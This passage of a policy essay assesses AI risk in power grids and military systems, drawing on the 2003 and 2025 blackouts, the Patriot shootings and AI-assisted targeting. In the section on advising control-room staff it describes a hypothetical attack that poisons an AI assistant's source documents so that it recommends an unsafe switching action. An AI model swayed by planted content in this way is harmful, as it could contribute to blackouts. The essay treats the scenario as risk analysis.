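The European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company with 100 systems in the same proportions as the 2023 sample would have 40 whose classification is unclear. If those estimates applied to each, treating all 40 as high-risk would cost roughly €1 million to €1.6 million. Treating them all as exempt would avoid that cost but could leave dangerous systems without safeguards.

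Case-by-case criteria require someone to assess each deployment, and that person often works for the organisation that would benefit from a lower risk classification. The AI Act has the same weakness in its exemption for minor tasks, which providers assess themselves, but its list of high-risk uses at least limits how many systems they can argue about.

The American approach seems better designed. It presumes that listed uses are high-impact and applies a general test to everything else, so most users get a quick answer, and an unlisted use can still qualify if its consequences are serious enough. The AI Act is less balanced because a provider can argue that a system should be exempt from the Annex III list, but regulators must wait for the Commission to add an unlisted one, however dangerous it is.

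Research is not one of the Act's eight high-risk areas, so the Commission can't classify the internal use of AI agents to train other models as high-risk. That would require new legislation. The Act also generally exempts research and testing that take place before a system goes on the market, though its separate rules for general-purpose models may still apply to the companies involved.

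## Critical infrastructure: power grids and other control systems

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. About 80% of the owners and operators are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*.

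The European concept is similar. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes it as assets or systems essential to vital functions of society, such as health, safety and economic well-being. Both definitions address severity but leave out how a failure spreads and how much time people have to stop it.

The lists of sectors differ too. A 2013 presidential directive named 16 sectors in the United States, and an EU directive from 2022 names 11:

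| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Energy, transport, health, food, government | Energy, transport, health, food, government |
| On both lists, but divided differently | Financial services; water and wastewater; communications; information technology | Banking; financial markets; drinking water; wastewater; digital infrastructure |
| Separate sectors on one list only | Chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, dams, defence industry, emergency services, nuclear reactors | Space |

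The United States classes "commercial facilities", which include shopping centres and stadiums, as a critical infrastructure sector. A chatbot that sells stadium tickets therefore works in critical infrastructure in the United States but not in Europe, although its errors are equally harmless in both places.

AI is not a separate sector on either list. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to add it, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argued that other critical sectors already depend on AI companies and data centres, so a single attack on these companies or data centres could affect many industries.

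### Why a power grid meets all three criteria

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, even though batteries can now store some power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that alternating current in North America normally runs at 60 cycles per second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Large deviations can damage turbines, so automatic devices cut off power to blocks of customers if the frequency falls too far.

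Operators also have little control over the route that electricity takes. It divides among all the available paths between power stations and customers, so when a line fails, its load shifts to other lines almost instantly. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each carries 60% of its safe maximum. If one fails, the other two carry 90%. If another fails, the last line would have to carry 180%, so it fails as well. In general, if n identical lines each carry a share u of their maximum and k of them fail, then

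load on each remaining line = u × n / (n − k)

Grid operators therefore follow the "N-1 criterion", which requires the grid to be able to lose its most important line or generator without overloading the rest. The three lines meet this criterion as long as each carries no more than 67% of its maximum. The North American rules in force in 2003 gave operators up to 30 minutes after a loss to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

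A power grid meets the criteria of severity and limited time. A blackout can cut off power to tens of millions of people, and a few very large blackouts account for much of the total damage. Protective devices can disconnect a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second, and instability can develop within a few cycles of the current.

The complexity of power grids is less obvious. Perrow classed them as systems with linear interactions, and in a grid with three lines it is easy to predict what a failure will do. But the computer model that grid operators used in 2003 to trace power flows in eastern North America had more than 6,000 generators and 55,000 lines and transformers. Nobody can watch a network of that size directly, so operators depend on software to monitor it, and that software can also fail.

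### The North American blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. It had got stuck on one alarm while new data piled up. The rest of the system still collected valid measurements, but nothing warned the operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

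At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the software in its stuck state and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens could take up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual one to three. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

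Three high-voltage lines then failed within 36 minutes, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each touched a tree that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44% of that limit. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside the control room noticed that something was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring power company called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information because his own system showed nothing. A nuclear plant and two regional coordinators also called. At 15:42 an operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working. They discussed a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information.

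According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators could have prevented the cascade until 16:05:57, when a fourth high-voltage line disconnected. They could have changed the output of power stations or cut off some customers to relieve the remaining lines. Once the fourth line disconnected, people could no longer stop the cascade. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and an estimated 50 million people were in the affected area. Some of them had no electricity for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

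Automatic protection made the cascade faster. Many lines had devices meant to disconnect them during a short circuit, but they couldn't distinguish a short circuit from the high currents and low voltages of a strained grid. The devices disconnected undamaged lines, and this overloaded others.

The alarm software controlled nothing, but its failure helped black out a large part of two countries because the operators relied on it. AI played no part in this blackout, but an AI monitor that stops reporting problems could mislead operators in the same way.

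The case also shows that the time available for human intervention depends on which event an assessor measures from. The final cascade took about seven minutes, which was too short for people to intervene. But the operators had an hour from the first line failure to the last chance to prevent the cascade, and almost two hours from the alarm failure. For most of that time, they didn't know there was a problem.

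But working alarms might not have been enough. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), says the cause was not simply a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. The official investigation also blamed FirstEnergy for understanding its own grid poorly and neglecting tree trimming, and the regional coordinator for providing weak support.

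### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two from unaffected grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because it involved a cascade of rising voltage.

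Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the energy that alternating current moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields. If equipment on the grid absorbs too little of it, the voltage rises. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage further because they produce reactive power.

The voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. The Spanish and French grid operators also had to counter oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked but reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range.

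ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the times of the collapse:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
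| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal, generators had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When high voltage made some of them disconnect, the voltage rose further and more disconnected. The first three losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the demand that Spain lost. The trade publication Digital Substation puts that lost demand at 25,638 megawatts and reports that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

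Several safeguards were too slow or of the wrong kind. Spain had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but operators connected them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32 about 58% of the capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The grid also began cutting off customers automatically, which helps when there is too little electricity but couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

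AI didn't cause this blackout either. The blackout's main lesson for AI is that people may have only seconds to act once a cascade starts. The Spanish operators had 24 seconds between the first loss in the table and the separation from France, compared with an hour for FirstEnergy's operators. In that time, only automatic equipment could have responded reliably.

The equipment didn't need to be AI, though. ENTSO-E's experts recommend measures such as better voltage control by generators, and say the solutions are already technically feasible. An AI system trained only on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind of cascade. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI struggles in such situations because it relies on patterns in past data.

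The Iberian case also makes it harder to agree with Perrow that power grids are linear. The operators' fix for one problem contributed to another, and generators that protected themselves made the grid less stable. ENTSO-E's panel found a combination of factors rather than a single cause.

### Where AI fits in a control system

Power grids and water plants rely on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on using AI in these systems. The NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed.

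The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial organisation's equipment into levels. Level 0 is closest to the physical process, and Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks:

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices such as valves and motors | Supplies data for training AI models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
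| 2 | Control-room displays and supervisory systems | Detecting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, analyse data and look for cyber threats |

At Levels 0 to 3, operators typically use predictive models that learn from measurements such as temperature and vibration. Large language models usually work at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the organisation's control network.

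The levels describe where an AI system is, not how much harm it can do. An AI agent on an office network may have a password for the control system, just as the agent at PocketOS found a token that could delete live data. A small model on a Level 1 controller may only be able to switch a pump to its safe state. An assessor therefore has to trace what the system can reach and who relies on its output.

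### Three uses on the same grid

#### Predicting generator maintenance

CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. The owner wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the agencies list is that the owner might replace equipment too early. This would waste money, but staff would have up to 30 days to check the prediction first.

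If the AI misses a fault, the generator may stop without warning. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion can survive the loss of one generator, so this use is normally not high-stakes. But if 20 power stations use the same model and it misses the same defect in all of them, several generators could fail in the same heatwave. The risk also rises if owners stop regular inspections because they trust the AI.

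#### Advising control-room staff

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a grid operator that uses an AI assistant to help with incidents. The assistant reads manuals, incident reports and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks sensible but is unsafe. A tired staff member handling many alarms accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other software reuses the wrong information, which delays the recovery.

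In this hypothetical scenario, the assistant can't switch anything itself, but it can still contribute to a blackout, and the operator may have little time to check its advice. An outdated manual could lead to the same recommendation, so the argument doesn't depend on the attack.

This use is high-stakes when operators depend on the advice during an emergency. It is less so when they use it to plan next month's work and engineers test each plan in a simulation. Thapa and colleagues also describe how a corrupted demand forecast could lead to a wrong decision about which power stations to run, causing lines to disconnect and the outage to spread. This is another reason to doubt the European Commission's draft view that forecasting grid imbalances is too indirect to be high-risk.

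#### Acting directly on the grid

An AI system that can open and close switches or change the output of power stations most clearly meets all three criteria. It could start a cascade without anyone approving the action, and people might have little time to correct it, as the Iberian case shows.

The stakes still depend on what an AI controller is permitted to do. Suppose one controller can adjust a single battery by up to 5 megawatts, and another can disconnect any power station in the country. Errors by the battery controller would be small compared with the 355 megawatts that Spain lost at 12:32:57. The same model could run both controllers, but only the second could easily break the N-1 criterion by disconnecting several power stations at once.

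| Use | Likely worst harm | Can it spread? | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Loss of one generator | Rarely, unless many owners share a fault | Up to 30 days for a false warning, possibly none for a missed fault |
| Advising staff | Regional blackout | Yes, if staff act on bad advice | Minutes or hours before they act, perhaps seconds afterwards |
| Acting on the grid | Regional or national blackout | Yes, if permissions are broad | Often seconds or less |

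### What the agencies ask of operators

The agencies warn that adding AI usually makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. They also warn that AI can tie actions together more tightly, which raises the risk of a cascading failure. These warnings match Perrow's two conditions for a system accident.

The strongest warning in the December 2025 guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. A language model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and its answers can vary for the same input. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the best ones still sometimes guess at facts, and a grid operator can't safely act on an invented voltage reading.

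Before buying an AI system, operators should consider whether established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, the agencies advise them to:

- test it on separate equipment before connecting it to a live system
- send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it
- limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
- define safe operating limits and return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI falls outside them
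- require suppliers to disclose AI features, and make sure that operators can turn them off

The agencies also want staff to keep the skills to run equipment without AI, and to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. FirstEnergy's operators had other sources of information in 2003, including phone calls, but they trusted their own system more.

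Operators should also know how many false alarms to expect for each correct warning. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and ten will fail in the next 30 days. If the AI detects 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines, it gives nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Staff who find that roughly 85% of the warnings are wrong may start to ignore them, even though the AI classifies almost 95% of the machines correctly.

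The guidance is sensible, but it isn't binding, and the agencies recommend keeping a person involved without explaining how that person could act in time. They do urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

### Human approval when there is no time

Thapa and colleagues collect evidence on how quickly AI must respond in critical infrastructure. They quote an earlier review of language models in cybersecurity, which refers to infrastructure that needs a response in under 500 milliseconds. The review suggests using fast, fixed rules for most cases and a language model only for selected ones. On a North American grid, a protective device can disconnect a line in under 100 milliseconds, or six cycles of the current.

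Thapa and colleagues argue that researchers too often measure how fast or accurately a tool detects a problem. Operators need to know the full response time, including a final step to confirm that the problem is contained. FirstEnergy's IT staff left out this step when they restarted the server at 15:08, and the alarms still did not work.

Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching human involvement to the consequences of an error and the urgency of the task. They distinguish four arrangements:

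- Human out of the loop: the AI acts alone within fixed limits, for example to balance loads within milliseconds.
- Human on the loop: the AI acts, but a person watches and can take over. They suggest this for predictive maintenance and steady operation.
- Human in the loop: the AI can't act until a person approves. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as reconnecting parts of a grid after an outage.
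- Human in command: people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them. This is for crises that involve political or ethical choices.

An organisation can use several of these at once. For example, a grid operator might let AI balance a battery's output automatically but require approval before it reconnects a city.

A decision can be too urgent to wait for the human approval that its consequences call for. In the Iberian blackout, the consequences were serious enough to require approval, but 24 seconds was hardly enough time to get it. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation in such cases if engineers have made it safe through the system's design and safeguards. CISA and ASD's ACSC are more cautious about AI control without a person in the loop.

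The disagreement is smaller if people make the important decisions in advance. Engineers could let an automatic controller connect shunt reactors when voltage is high, but limit how many it can connect at once and give it no authority over power stations. Ordinary software could do this job, but the same limits could apply to an AI model if a separate device enforced them.

In a joint 2024 paper, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States consider both the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI system that only suggests inspection dates would rank low on both, while one that controlled a reactor's cooling would rank high on both. Urgency matters less in nuclear plants because conventional automatic systems already deal with fast faults.

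A reactor also has a safe state that a grid lacks. If the AI behaves strangely, operators can shut down the reactor and keep cooling it, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent. Shutting down a nuclear plant for safety can even make a blackout more likely, because it removes electricity from a grid that may already be short of it, as happened in 2003.

### How much infrastructure operators use AI

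Operators already use AI for many tasks, although there is little public evidence of how often it controls equipment. OpenMined lists data displays for control systems, real-time load management and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. According to the joint guidance, some modern controllers run small AI models, and suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices. An operator may therefore acquire AI with a replacement part, without separately deciding to use it.

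Lee (2026) warned in September that industrial companies were adopting AI faster than they were improving security monitoring (*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes AI as becoming essential to running the American energy grid, transport and communications, and says that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks.

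Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues compare the situation with AI to that period, and want safeguards now, before AI becomes so embedded that removing it or fixing its problems would cost too much. They also expect AI to replace some human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene. This could weaken one of the main safeguards in the joint guidance, because an operator can't return to manual control if nobody still knows how.

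To show what is at stake, they contrast a bank, where an AI failure might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cut off power and water. The contrast is a little unfair because it compares a minor failure at a bank with a major one at a utility. An AI error that stopped a country's card payments would be far worse than a false maintenance warning at a power station.

AI and critical infrastructure can depend on each other. AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's AI assistant runs in a distant data centre, a blackout could cut it off just when staff need help restoring power. The operator can reduce this risk by running the assistant on site with emergency power, or by practising the recovery without it.

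Evidence that AI has caused cascades across infrastructure is still limited. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which only 23 dealt with how AI failures could spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of observing such cascades. Most claims about them therefore rest on reasoning and on older failures such as the two blackouts, though the gap doesn't mean that cascades are unlikely.

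### How AI could make grids safer

Keeping AI out of infrastructure also has risks, because people and ordinary software make mistakes. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* predicts that AI will give operators more capable systems and better tools to detect and respond to cyber threats. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and robots that inspect power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms. These machines can find faults early and keep people out of dangerous places.

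Such tools might have helped prevent the 2003 blackout. An AI monitor might have noticed that some of FirstEnergy's charts had gone flat because their data had stopped updating, which nobody in the control room reported. It could also have compared the neighbouring company's information about the disconnected line with FirstEnergy's own data. But a simple program that raised an alarm when the alarm software stopped would have caught the original fault. The operators might also have dismissed the AI's warning, as they dismissed the phone calls.

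The trees are a better example. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but in the spring of 2003 the inspectors reported fewer problems than in earlier years. The investigators concluded that flights alone were a poor way to judge the distance between a tree and the line above it. AI could measure that distance from drone images or laser scans and list the places where crews should cut first. A false alarm would waste a crew's trip, and a missed tree would leave the company no worse off than before, provided it kept its other inspections. The AI would not need any connection to the control system.

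## Military uses: from archive work to nuclear command

Armed forces use AI for tasks as ordinary as ordering spare parts and as dangerous as choosing targets, so a system's military owner reveals little about its stakes. Between the archive system and nuclear weapons lies a range of uses:

| Use | Likely worst harm | How an error can spread | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering supplies | A unit runs out of parts, fuel or blood | Other units wait for the same stock | Weeks in peacetime, perhaps hours in battle |
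| Summarising intelligence | A false report leads to an attack on the wrong people | Analysts copy the claim into later reports and target lists | Days or months, if someone checks the original |
| Recommending targets | An attack kills civilians or friendly troops | One outdated database can produce many wrong targets | Minutes to days before the attack, none afterwards |
| Air and missile defence | A battery destroys a friendly aircraft or misses a missile | Several batteries may share the same fault | Seconds to a few minutes |
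| Warning of nuclear attack | Leaders retaliate against an attack that isn't happening | The other side retaliates in turn | Minutes |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | The other side retaliates in turn | None, because nobody can recall a missile |

The order from archive work to nuclear command is only approximate, because the stakes of a task also depend on the circumstances. A system that sends fuel to the wrong depot may delay a training exercise by a day, but in a war it could strand a brigade.

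The stakes of using AI to summarize intelligence are easy to underestimate because the software doesn't control a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any system that needs modern AI to work and that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice and a person supervises it. This would cover software whose summaries are used to draw up a target list, but not software that orders spare parts.

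### An opponent who tries to cause errors

Unlike the storms that damage power grids, an enemy deliberately looks for a weapon's weak points. Suppose a system that identifies vehicles makes one error in every 10,000 test images. If the enemy finds out which paint pattern caused the error and puts it on every truck, the system could misidentify all of them. The rate of accidental errors on randomly chosen images therefore doesn't show how often someone could cause errors on purpose.

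The deception can be simple. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, gives an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

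Armed forces also have little data from wartime, when performance matters most, because they have to test weapons in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar surroundings. A system trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics. Engineers can widen the gap if they repeatedly adjust the system during those tests, because they unintentionally fit it to the test site.

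Two opposing AI systems can also escalate a conflict by responding to each other. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system on a border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has automated its patrol too, the exchange could grow before either headquarters hears about it. Suppose each system responds with 1.2 times the force it faced. At one response a second, the force would grow to 38 times its starting level in 20 seconds. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink to about an eighth in the same time. Neither army can learn which would happen by testing only its own system, because the outcome depends on how both respond.

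### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it used conventional software, not modern machine learning, to classify objects in the sky, a job that armed forces now give to AI. People had little time to disagree with its classifications.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shooting. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their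 rules allowed. Both airmen were killed.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. That presumably includes the interceptor's flight, when it was too late to reconsider.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile in the second shooting, which killed the pilot.

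#### What the investigations blamed

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the Tornado's misidentification to a failure of its IFF transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, but it also named other causes:

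- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
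- Planners had not taken the batteries' positions into account when they set the return route.

This resembles the combinations of small failures that Perrow described. A working transponder alone would have prevented the shooting. A delay probably would have prevented it too, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found similar problems across the war. IFF had performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little data. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles during the war, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

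American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in total, and two of them were friendly aircraft, or 18%. Measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, the same two errors come to one in 20,500. If the units had engaged 900 missiles as well, the errors would have made up 0.2% of engagements, and the software could have looked highly accurate in the war its designers had in mind.

How certain a crew should be before firing depends on what each mistake would cost. If shooting down a friendly aircraft costs *a* lives and failing to stop a real missile costs *b*, firing is the better choice when

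chance that the target is a missile > a / (a + b)

With two people in the aircraft and ten at risk in the battery, the crew should fire only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 17%. Suppose the software is 1,000 times as likely to raise the alarm for a real missile as for a friendly aircraft. If there is one such missile for every 1,000 friendly aircraft, an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and the crew should fire. If there is one for every 10,000, the chance is 9%, and they should wait. Nobody can work this out in a minute, but planners could have set stricter criteria before the war, based on the missiles Iraq actually had.

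Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, traced the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, and neither the software updates nor the training fully dealt with the problem. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and drill them in routines rather than judgement.

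Hawley recommended making soldiers the real decision-makers and giving them much more expertise. This is harder than adding an approval step. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say, but they had neither the information nor the training to question what the screen showed.

### When waiting costs lives

More human control can also kill people if it makes a defence too slow. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The Register (2004) quotes the US audit report, which blamed a software problem. A small rounding error in the computer's timing had grown over about 100 hours to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the battery was looking for it in the wrong place.

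The Dhahran case is not an argument for removing people, because nobody there was too slow. But it does show that a missed missile can kill far more people than a wrong shot, since Patriot's two mistaken shootings in 2003 killed three people in total. Unlike the missile at Dhahran, none of the nine that Patriot engaged that year did any damage.

The case for automation is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Suppose 20 arrive within a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. The operator can approve six interceptions, and 14 missiles get through. If each kills five people on average, waiting for approval leads to 70 deaths. Firing automatically would be better even if it brought down several friendly aircraft.

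The Defense Science Board still wanted more operator control, partly because it expected future batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. One compromise would be to require operator approval while attacks are rare and many friendly aircraft are flying, then switch to automatic fire during a mass attack. Commanders would have to set the conditions for the switch in advance. An opponent might then use cheap decoys to trigger it, hoping the battery would shoot at friendly aircraft.

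### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

People usually have more time to check a building on a target list than an incoming missile, but AI can reduce that time by producing more targets to check. Tech Brew reported that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously. At full output, that is about 730 times as many. Unless the number of reviewers grew to match, each target got less attention.

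In a 2024 investigation by the magazine *+972*, Israeli intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was male. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily test either account.

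The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, including 1,000 on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity. The researcher Steven Feldstein said at an event held by CFR, an American think tank, that AI had assisted over 13,000 strikes. The main tool was Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system merges intelligence from many sources (179 in 2024) and lets people check the labels AI puts on objects.

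A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from that average how long anyone spent on a target. Twenty teams working around the clock would each have almost 29 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

#### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN count of 157 deaths, and other estimates are higher. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's part in the strike unclear. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that in July, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to release its findings.

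The Pentagon had still not published them in October, but Bloomberg had spoken to officials involved in the review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the other causes in Bloomberg's account as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline overstates the summary beneath it, which lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

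The armed forces respond to such concerns by saying that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, according to DefenseScoop. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human also made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reports. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

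Cooper and the witnesses could both be right. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated image as the software will probably approve the same wrong target, whether the review takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A recent photograph from another source would help more than a second look at the old one, but finding it takes time.

After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). AI verification could work well if it compares old records with new images, but it would add little if it drew on the same records as the original recommendation.

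Better image recognition wouldn't solve the problem either, because a system can recognise a building perfectly and still have the wrong information about who uses it. In US military tests reported by Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Newer models have probably narrowed or closed that gap.

Whether AI makes targeting safer for civilians remains disputed. CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which rose when the military introduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but it is a reason to ask for casualty data before accepting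 CSIS's more optimistic view.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and MIL-STD-882E covers engineering hazards rather than who decides to fire. The main American rule on that question is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

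The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, which addresses the problem of the Marines and the cardboard box. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

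Defensive weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from very fast or very large attacks don't need this senior approval if an operator supervises them. The exemption exists because people can't approve every interception in time, but it also means that senior officials give less scrutiny to the systems with the least time to respond.

A tool such as Maven probably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a person selects the target. The directive sets no minimum time for that person's review, so a 20-second check and a two-hour check can both count as human selection.

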